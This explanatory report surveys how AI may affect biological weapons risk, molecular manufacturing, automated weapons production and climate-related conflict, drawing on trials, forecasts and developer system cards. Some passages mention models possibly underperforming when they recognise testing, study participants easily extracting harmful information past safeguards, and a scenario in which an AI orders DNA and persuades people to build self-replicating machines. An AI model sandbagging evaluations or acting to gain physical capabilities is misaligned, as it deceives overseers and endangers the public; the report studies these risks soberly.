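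In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helps novices, rather than a model's own knowledge. They gave 57 novices biological problems that could be solved entirely on a computer. Some had AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores.

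That comparison favors the novices because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The uplift over the internet-only group is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices either failed to get the most out of the models or overruled good answers. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially harmful information.

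### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. It is the largest randomised trial of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

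The study randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave 76 access to the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

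The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. With completion rates this low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

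Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, including the two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without it. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome they had registered in advance.

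Participants with AI did tend to get further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more participants completed the step with AI than without it, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell over the weeks.

Together, the laboratory trial and the computer study suggest that AI helps people much more with answering questions than with completing experiments. The exact size of the gap is unclear because the studies differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success. The laboratory trial also did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and carry the work through from start to finish without separate tasks to guide them, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

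### Tacit knowledge and Aum Shinrikyo

Many biologists think the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, a beginner can read in a protocol that cells must be kept healthy, but needs experience to recognise unhealthy ones. If these biologists are right, improvements in AI's written answers will not help beginners much.

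The standard example of a failed attempt to make biological weapons is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money, and it tried for several years in the early 1990s. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but nobody died, partly because it had a nearly harmless strain used in vaccines. Its chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, was more effective and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. If an organisation with such resources could not make an effective biological weapon, a lone amateur with a chatbot should find it even harder.

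However, a lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of Aum's failure. The group also had the wrong strain, a factual mistake that better advice might have corrected. Its problems with production and release fit the tacit-knowledge explanation better. The case shows that money and university degrees are not enough for a successful biological attack, but it doesn't show how much difference good advice would have made.

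A reanalysis of the 2025 trial raises the same doubt. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a study by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to make several choices at a computer before doing any physical work. By the trial's original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

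According to their notebooks, many participants used the wrong materials or approach in their last attempts, and Rodriguez and colleagues count only 29 whose plan could have worked. The 12 successes are 21% of the 56 participants but 41% of those 29. Mistaken advice from the models therefore contributed to the failures, and the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues checked no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may overestimate how often everyone would succeed with a workable plan, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

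Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, add that tacit knowledge includes very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience is poor protection. The trial's results partly support this view, since 55.3% of people without AI learned to grow cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But very few people in either group finished all three core tasks, even with eight weeks, free materials and a working laboratory, so basic skills may be hard to combine even if each is easy to learn.

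The most important limitation is the age of the models. Participants had systems from mid-2025, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to a post from the AI testing organisation METR (2026), written by one of the trial's co-authors. Newer systems give better advice and can work with specialised tools, and users have had more practice with them. A larger effect is therefore plausible, but no one has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The same post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and proposes repeating such trials about every six months, which seems cheap next to the money now going into AI.

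Hong and colleagues also recruited only novices, which leaves out the people who might benefit most from a model's help. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions and notice more of the model's errors. An expert needs less help but may be able to use it for something more dangerous. A small effect in the trial therefore does not rule out a larger one among people with some training.

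### What developers say about their own models

Large AI companies set thresholds for dangerous biological abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This does not mean the companies have shown that the models do help.

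The companies' 2026 findings are self-assessments. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In another Anthropic trial from 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable, and nobody carried them out in a laboratory.

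*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of developers' methods, describes biological uplift as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". It finds that Anthropic is the only developer running uplift trials with experts, and that outsiders cannot replicate those trials. It also notes that some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then perform worse than they would in real use, so a low score could reflect this rather than a lack of ability.

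Other developers rely mainly on written questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes testing a model on the 107 virology questions that need no images and on another test about human pathogens. The report gives a reference score of 31% for the pathogen test, which is above the median for expert biologists, but notes that the experts answered only questions in their own fields. Models already beat experts on most such tests, so a high score no longer helps distinguish a worrying model from a harmless one.

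A developer could understate a danger to release a product, or overstate it to make the product sound impressive, and outsiders cannot easily check for either. Developers' assessments of their own models deserve the most weight when they go against the company's commercial interest, as when Anthropic reports that a model could help serious attackers.

### Expert forecasts and their range

No AI-assisted biological attack has caused an epidemic, so researchers can't calculate the risk from past cases and have asked experts to estimate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI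 could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. A later survey casts doubt on the simple reading that the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5%.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters who did not yet know the results of the laboratory trial. AI had already passed the virology test, yet the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys had somewhat different participants and definitions, but experts in 2025 seem to have overestimated the test's significance.

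These forecasters also overestimated how often the trial's AI group would succeed. Their median prediction was 27%, and the virologists among them predicted 40%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. After learning the result, they lowered their median forecast for an outbreak to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

So forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would pass written tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. They also disagree widely about the risk. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. The median is far too uncertain to use as a measurement and is best read as a sign that informed people take the risk seriously.

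Even a small annual chance of an epidemic can justify a large effort to prevent it. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate assumes a far larger gain from AI than any the 2025 trial found.

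The forecasts are more useful for comparing policies, because some of the same errors affect both estimates. In the 2025 survey, experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, up from a baseline of 0.3%. They put it at 0.4% if AI models were also protected and checks on synthetic DNA orders were compulsory, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The experts may be too optimistic about how well these safeguards would work, but they evidently think the danger can be controlled.

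### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies have a chance to stop an attack after someone has designed it but before laboratory work begins, whatever AI model the customer used. Screening software compares each order with known sequences of concern, and staff can then ask who the customer is and why they need the DNA.

AI design tools exposed a weakness in this system. They can propose proteins that may work like a dangerous one but have sequences that look different. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested the screening software with AI-generated variants of hazardous proteins. Of more than 75,000 variants, thousands passed undetected, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity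 measures, study shows*.

The researchers worked with the screening industry to repair the software and put the new version into use before publishing. GlobalSpec reports that it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second test. The researchers did not establish that the proteins would work, so many of the missed 3% may be harmless. The episode suggests that AI can weaken an existing safeguard without anyone noticing, and that defenders who look for the weakness first can repair most of it.

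Screening software may be harder to repair in future. The test used variants of proteins that the companies already knew to be dangerous. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting which entirely new proteins might be harmful a significant challenge. To catch those, the software would have to judge what a sequence does instead of what it resembles, which biologists often cannot do themselves.

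Screening also protects only where companies do it. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends compulsory screening of all but the shortest orders, customer verification, a central system to find suspicious patterns across orders, and licensing of sensitive laboratory equipment. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench are becoming more common, as Chan and colleagues note, so rules that cover only the large suppliers will gradually protect less.

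### Why defence may lag

AI also helps people protect against disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus would change and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Similar tools could improve diagnostic tests and find unusual patterns in hospital records or sewage.

Early detection is especially valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak is about 25 times as large after two weeks, so officials who notice it two weeks sooner have far fewer people to trace and treat. A good monitoring system also works whether a pathogen came from nature, an accident or an attack, so governments can justify paying for it even if they doubt that AI adds much to the danger.

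Faster science does not always lead to faster protection, as the COVID-19 vaccines show. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed an mRNA vaccine within days of seeing the new coronavirus's genome. Regulators first authorised mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in December, and most of the world waited longer to get them. The time went into testing, manufacturing and distribution. AI may shorten some of this work, but vaccine makers have to show that their products are safe for millions of healthy people, a requirement that attackers don't face.

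Defence also depends on public money and cooperation between many institutions, both of which tend to decline once a crisis has passed. METR similarly argues that filters for dangerous requests to AI take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will have them too late. The drawback of acting early is that filters also refuse some legitimate questions from scientists, including vaccine researchers.

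### How biology differs from nuclear weapons

Unlike enriched uranium or plutonium, many pathogens occur in nature, and they multiply. An inspector who counts the material in a freezer therefore learns little about how much there could be next month, so biology has no close equivalent to arms control that tracks stocks of material.

The difference in cost between nuclear and biological programmes is also large. Hong and colleagues equipped a laboratory and supported 153 people in it for eight weeks as part of a $1.9 million project. The project did not produce a weapon, and the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which had tens of thousands of employees, suggests that a reliable one would cost much more. But even a large biological programme needs nothing as expensive as an enrichment plant, and a wealthy group may be able to afford a small one.

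Biological weapons work is hard to detect from outside. A vaccine factory and a weapons laboratory can use much of the same equipment, and a biological programme has no equivalent of a nuclear test to reveal it. When Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo, neighbours complained about a foul smell, but the authorities did not discover the programme at the time.

It can also be hard to tell who was responsible, or even whether an outbreak was deliberate. After the deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government, which had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. In the United States, letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The FBI took almost seven years to identify its main suspect, an army scientist, who killed himself before a trial. A National Academy of Sciences review later found that the scientific evidence alone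 could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against. A state that could release a pathogen without being identified would have less to fear. Most governments would still have a reason for restraint, because a contagious disease might reach their own people, but this gives no reason for restraint to a group like Aum, whose leader preached that the end of the world was near.

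## How AI might affect nanotechnology and weapons manufacture

A tiny amount of a pathogen can become dangerous because pathogens multiply by themselves, but weapons have to be built, and a country that wants twice as many missiles usually spends years building factories and training workers. Molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines, could remove that delay. The machines could also build copies of themselves. Molecular manufacturing does not exist today, and scientists disagree about whether it ever will. AI might help researchers invent it. Even if it proves impossible, AI could speed up weapons production with ordinary robots and 3D printers.

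### Three technologies called nanotechnology

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A DNA molecule is about two nanometres wide, and a human hair at least 50,000. Nanotechnology covers work with structures of up to about 100 nanometres, so people use the word for very different things:

- *Nanomaterials* are already on sale, for example as particles in sunscreen. Armed forces want them mainly for lighter and stronger equipment. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, notes that carbon nanotubes have about 100 times the tensile strength of steel at a sixth of its density, but to exploit this, manufacturers would have to make long fibres from them.
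- *Structures made from DNA or protein* exist in laboratories. Researchers design molecules that fold up or stick together in a chosen shape, as molecules in living cells do. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gives the example of the bacterial ribosome, a molecular machine that makes proteins. Its parts, about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, will join up by themselves in a test tube.
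- *Molecular manufacturing* is a proposal by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). His machines would put molecules in place one after another under computer control. Nobody has built one.

Progress with sunscreen or DNA shapes therefore does not show that molecular manufacturing is close. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, observes that the new class of weapons that would alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". The US government seems to have made a similar judgement. The military share of its national nanotechnology programme was around 30% until 2008, then gradually fell to about 10%.

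### What a molecular factory would have to do

Drexler compares his proposal to an ordinary factory. Conveyors would carry molecules to tiny positioning devices, which would press each molecule against the product at an exact spot so that it bonded there. He calls this mechanosynthesis. Larger devices would join the small parts into bigger ones, so that a desktop-sized factory could make objects large enough to see and use, including more factories. It would work quickly because small parts can move back and forth faster than large ones. Drexler estimates that making the moving parts a million times smaller would multiply output per kilogram of machinery by a million.

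A molecular factory would also have to make very few mistakes. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of being misplaced, a device with a million parts would come out perfect 37% of the time. With ten million parts, only about one device in 22,000 would be perfect. The National Research Council points out that simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so its yield becomes negligible beyond some level of complexity. Living cells and ordinary factories cope by removing bad parts early and tolerating some faults, and a molecular factory would need to do the same.

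### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of molecular assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which he and Drexler debated the idea. Smalley had first argued that a robot could not handle single atoms with tiny fingers, because the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and the atom would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and chemical bonds would hold the atoms within them in place.

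Smalley then changed his objection. He argued that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but rarely the one the designer wants. Precise control, he said, takes something like an enzyme, which surrounds the molecules and guides them. Known enzymes work in water and cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. To get enzyme-like control without water, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Smalley suspected that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably by mechanical positioning.

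Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He cited calculations in *Nanosystems* but no working device.

Smalley's first objection did not apply to Drexler's proposal, and he overstated the second. The National Research Council mentions that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. But Drexler needed a long list of reliable reactions and had demonstrated none. Altmann thought the exchange clarified little, and he knew of no peer-reviewed paper refuting the basic concept. He concluded that people should take molecular manufacturing seriously as a possibility because it does not obviously contradict the laws of nature.

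Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to assess whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In 2006 its committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices. For Drexler's more ambitious systems, it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would reach. The structures might be easy to build with the right tools, but those tools did not exist. Researchers could model the tools on a computer, but showing that a structure would be stable did not show them how to make it.

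The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets in space and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within a few decades, but no one has built a space elevator.

### Arsenals that could grow during a crisis

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) makes the main security argument, which begins with the cost of production. Machines that copied themselves would need little more than raw materials and energy, and most countries have enough raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. Advanced systems might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, one gram of machinery would become a million tonnes in ten hours, after 40 doublings.

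A government could then expand its forces during a crisis instead of over decades, and a delay would harm it far more than it does now. Gubrud calculates that each generation of copying a country missed would leave it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. The table compares two rivals that have equal arsenals and can double them at the same rate, but one starts first. It shows how many times larger the early starter's arsenal would be while both are still growing.

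| Time to double | One-month lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| One month | 2 | 8 |
| One week | about 20 | about 8,000 |

If two countries' arsenals double every year, a month's lead gives the first country 6% more weapons, and the slower country has time to negotiate. If they double every week, the same lead gives the first country twenty times as many weapons.

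That advantage would also be temporary. If both countries ran out of materials at 1,000 times their original arsenals, the leader would reach the limit after ten weeks and its rival about a month later. The leader would have to attack within that month or lose its advantage. Its rival, knowing this, might attack early in the build-up. Altmann (2004), in *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, likewise expects a race in autonomous military production and pressure for pre-emptive attack.

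Arms control would have trouble slowing this down. Treaties usually limit the number of weapons, which inspectors can count. According to a passage quoted in Airminded's *The nanobot will always get through* (2007), Altmann thinks that nearly unlimited cheap production would "contradict the very idea of quantitative arms control". Inspectors would instead have to find the production machines, which could be small and look the same as civilian equipment. They would have to find every machine if a single hidden one could start a build-up.

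Gubrud is somewhat less pessimistic about verification. Large stockpiles of weapons are hard to hide, so countries that agreed to monitoring on their territory could assure each other that they were not building up arms. But he expects a weak agreement like this to collapse in a serious crisis.

Energy limits weaken the argument about speed. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 million joules of electricity. If molecular manufacturing needed only a fifth of that, the last fifteen-minute doubling on the way to a million tonnes would still use electricity faster than the world generates it. A country that devoted ten large power stations to the work would need about twelve days to make a million tonnes. Output would be steady instead of doubling, so a country that started a month early would have made twice as much as its rival after two months but only 9% more after a year. A head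 start would therefore matter less than in the table, though twelve days is still short enough for a build-up within a crisis.

Nuclear weapons would also restrain an attacker, since a twentyfold lead in other weapons is little use against a country that can still destroy the attacker's cities. Gubrud accepts this for the early stages, but he thinks deep shelters, masses of interceptors and insect-sized sabotage devices could later weaken nuclear deterrence, and that a country falling behind might respond by building many more warheads. He doubts that any country will get far enough ahead to disarm the others safely, but expects fear that one might to drive an arms race anyway.

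### Design is easier to speed up than fabrication

Gubrud also argued that AI could cause a similar arms race without molecular machines. The need for people has always limited how fast countries produce weapons, because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to take part. A production system that needed no people could in principle build another like itself, although much more slowly than a molecular one. He thought the world would have some time to get used to molecular manufacturing if it came before advanced AI. If AI came first, as is clearly happening, the step from breakthrough to mass production might be too fast to control.

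AI's clearest contribution so far is in protein design. In February 2025, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported using AI to design enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps, which designers had long found difficult. The AI-written virus genomes described in the previous section are another example, though most did not work.

Such results matter for Drexler's plan because it begins with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid. Researchers would use those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, then build better machines in stages. AI makes the first stage more plausible and partly meets Smalley's demand for enzyme-like tools. His objection about materials still stands, because the new enzymes, like natural ones, work in water. Nobody has made the equipment needed for the later stages, so AI developers have no data from it to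 train on.

If a project needed four years of design and six years of building and testing, an AI that finished the design instantly would still leave six years of work. The AI could shorten those six years only if its designs failed less often or if machines did the testing.

Automated laboratories are an attempt to do the second. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments for a robotic laboratory, which tried more than 30,000 mixtures over six rounds. They said this work had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by about 40%. That is a useful gain, on a task that suits robots because each test is small, quick and easy to measure. The companies were reporting on their own products, and the experiment improved a known process without inventing a new one.

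Claims of new discoveries have been less reliable. In 2023 the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in many cases the robot had probably made a known compound whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the computer predicted. The developers defended the more modest claim that the A-Lab can make materials without human help, which is easier to automate than identifying what has been made.

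A widely praised paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials after getting an AI tool. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. AI may still speed up materials research, but the most quoted measurement of its effect cannot be used as evidence.

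### Whether a very capable AI could do it quickly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that today's slow progress is weak evidence of what a much more intelligent AI could do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that such an AI would find ways to act on the physical world that people have not thought of, and that molecular machinery is one candidate. Living cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves. A bacterium can do it in about twenty minutes, close to the speed that Gubrud assumed.

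In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs proteins, orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix the results. The proteins would form a crude machine, which would build a better one. He and Soares do not insist that an AI would take this route. They compare the situation to playing a strong chess program, where a person can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves.

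Sceptics can reply that chess programs know all the rules of chess and can play millions of practice games at almost no cost. Scientists know the basic equations of chemistry, but solving them exactly is impossibly slow for all but small molecules, so computers use approximations that scientists have to check by experiment. Bacteria are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they make more bacteria, not engines or computer chips.

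Experiments so far give the sceptics some support. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, received a five-year grant to test proposals for mechanosynthesis. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms with the tip of a microscope, but did not build diamond structures of the kind Drexler describes. A physicist who writes as "titotal" reviewed the field in 2023 and found little practical work still under way on such structures. This record shows that people are far from building them, but so few have tried that it is weak evidence about what is possible.

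Much of the disagreement is about how many experiments an AI would have to do one after another. If it needed 1,000 rounds, each lasting a day and depending on the one before, the work would take almost three years however fast the AI could think. With 50 rounds, it would take less than two months. No one knows which figure is closer, or whether any number would be enough. Governments have no good reason to plan for molecular weapons in the next few years, but Smalley's objections do not guarantee that a system much more capable than any chemist would be unable to develop them.

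### Printers, robots and cheap drones

Ordinary automation is likely to affect weapons production much sooner. 3D printing (additive manufacturing) builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, so one machine can make many different parts without new tools. *Double or Nothing* (Montgomery, 2020) lists it with AI and advanced communications as a technology whose spread could threaten strategic stability if governments leave it unchecked. In 2017, the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads warned that improved printing could open "new and worrisome pathways" to nuclear weapons.

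*Bio Plus X*, a SIPRI study by Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019), examines how 3D printing, AI and robotics could help someone make or deliver biological weapons. It found that all three could automate steps previously done by hand. They are also hard to control because they are dual-use, mostly civilian and increasingly digital, and an export officer can't stop an emailed design file at the border the way they could stop a crate. However, Brockmann and colleagues warned against exaggerating the risk, since using these tools to make weapons still took considerable expertise.

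AI has since reduced the need for some of that expertise, for example by helping to write control software and adjust designs. It has done less to reduce the need for supplies. A 3D printer can make a drone's frame but not its explosives, computer chips, batteries or motors.

Ukraine shows how fast production can grow with existing technology. Its defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. If purchases tripled in a year, they doubled about every seven and a half months, and a side one month ahead would have about 10% more drones. That is fast by historical standards but much slower than the weekly doubling that would make an early strike tempting. Ukrainian manufacturers also relied heavily on Chinese components, so a supplier could have slowed production.

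Small drones have also made one of the main arms control proposals in this field impractical. In 2005 Altmann recommended a ban, with very few exceptions, on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. Many of the attack drones now used in Ukraine are about that size, and armies that depend on them are unlikely to give them up.

Flexible civilian factories could recreate part of Gubrud's problem without self-replicating machines. If a country used 1% of its robotic factories for weapons and could switch the rest within a month, its weapons output could in theory rise a hundredfold. Shortages of explosives and chips would keep the real increase far lower. Still, a rival that counted only finished weapons would miss most of the threat, and it could not demand the closure of factories that make cars and washing machines. China would have the most to gain from this, as it installed more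 than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

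## How climate change interacts with AI and nuclear weapons

Factories, robots and data centres all need energy, and for more than a century most of the world's energy has come from coal, oil and gas. These fuels changed the international order as much as any weapon did, but burning them also causes climate change, whose harms arrive decades later. AI can worsen climate change, because data centres use a lot of electricity, or limit it by making other industries more efficient. The clearest link between nuclear weapons and the climate is that a nuclear war might cool the Earth within weeks and ruin harvests far from the fighting.

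### Coal, oil and naval power

A steamship could keep to a schedule against the wind, but it had to stop for coal every few thousand miles. In the late nineteenth century Britain had excellent coal in South Wales and coaling stations from Gibraltar to Hong Kong, so its navy could operate almost anywhere. Britain could also make long voyages difficult for others. In October 1904 Russia sent its Baltic fleet about 18,000 nautical miles to fight Japan, a British ally. Britain refused to supply the fleet, so it relied on German coal ships and sailed with extra coal piled on its decks. Japan destroyed most of the fleet at Tsushima in May 1905. Poor training and gunnery probably mattered more than coal in the battle, but a fleet with its own coaling stations would have arrived sooner and in better condition.

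Before the First World War the Royal Navy began to change from coal to oil, because oil holds about a third more energy per ton than good coal and sailors can pump it instead of shovelling it. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty from 1911, ordered a class of fast battleships that burned only oil. But Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil, so in 1914 the government paid about £2 million for a controlling share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. The navy's fuel now depended partly on wells in Persia, which gave Britain a new reason to keep other powers out of the Persian Gulf.

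By 1941 Japan was buying about 80% of its oil from the United States. When Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. In 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. In 1980 President Carter declared that the United States would use force if an outside power tried to gain control of the Persian Gulf.

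Railways and electricity rewarded countries that could reorganise their industry. Oil also gave influence to countries that had little industry but had oil under their territory. Solar and wind power may reduce that kind of influence. China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, which worries other governments. But a country that loses access to new panels can keep using its old ones for decades, whereas one that loses access to oil runs short within months.

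### Climate and armed conflict

Much of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1904 is still in the air, so warming depends on the total that people have ever emitted. Every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by roughly 0.45 °C. The world is already about 1.4 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and it now emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds almost 0.02 °C. The United States, the European Union and Britain have produced more than 40% of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels, while many of the worst losses fall on poor countries in the tropics.

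Researchers have disagreed for years about whether such losses lead to war. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) looked for points the two sides could agree on. From about 65 candidates, they chose a group of experts with different disciplines and opposing views, 11 of whom took part. Each expert gave a private interview lasting six to eight hours. The interviewers asked for extreme values before best guesses, and had the experts explain how they might be wrong. The group then met for two days, and members could revise their answers afterward.

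The study covered organised fighting within countries, such as civil wars. The experts' best estimates of how much of the risk of such conflict climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%, and all of them regarded 10% as possible. They ranked climate low among 16 causes, and put low economic development, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence at the top. They were more uncertain about climate's influence than about that of any other cause.

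Climate seems to affect conflict mainly through the economy. A drought can ruin a harvest and leave young men with less to lose by joining a rebel group. But shortages can also reduce fighting, because people who spend more time looking for food have less time to fight, and communities sometimes respond by cooperating. Mach and colleagues found that the most important causes of war depended relatively little on climate, and that the causes most sensitive to it, such as economic shocks, were among the less important.

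The experts expected the effect to grow. On average, they thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase in risk at 13% if the world warms by about 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and 26% at about 4 °C, though individual estimates for 4 °C ranged from 10% to 50%. Hendrix (2019), a member of the group, described this as a five-fold increase under "business as usual". That label is now out of date, because current policies put the world on course for something under 3 °C by 2100. The five-fold figure is also a loose comparison, because the 5% is a share of past conflicts and the 26% is the probability of a future change.

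Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, objects that the study is ambiguous about whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. The study's definition of climate includes ordinary droughts and the natural El Niño cycle, so a revolt after a dry year in 1920 could count towards the 3–20% even if human emissions had nothing to do with it. The distinction matters for policy because cutting emissions would not have prevented that revolt.

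Syria shows how hard it is to establish whether climate change contributed to a particular war. A severe drought struck the country between 2006 and 2010, and civil war followed in 2011. Some climate scientists calculated that warming had made such a drought two to three times as likely, and argued that displaced farmers added to the unrest. Critics replied that the drought had displaced far fewer people than those accounts assumed, and that cuts to fuel and farming subsidies had also driven farmers off the land. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, again judged that climate had a weak influence on conflict compared with social and economic causes.

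### Testing the phrase "threat multiplier"

In 2007 a group of retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier", and governments have used the phrase ever since. Taken literally, it means that climate change increases existing risks in proportion to their size, which can be tested. If climate change raised the risk of civil war by a fifth everywhere, the annual risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.12% in a stable country and from 5% to 6% in a fragile one, so most of the harm would fall on countries that were already in danger.

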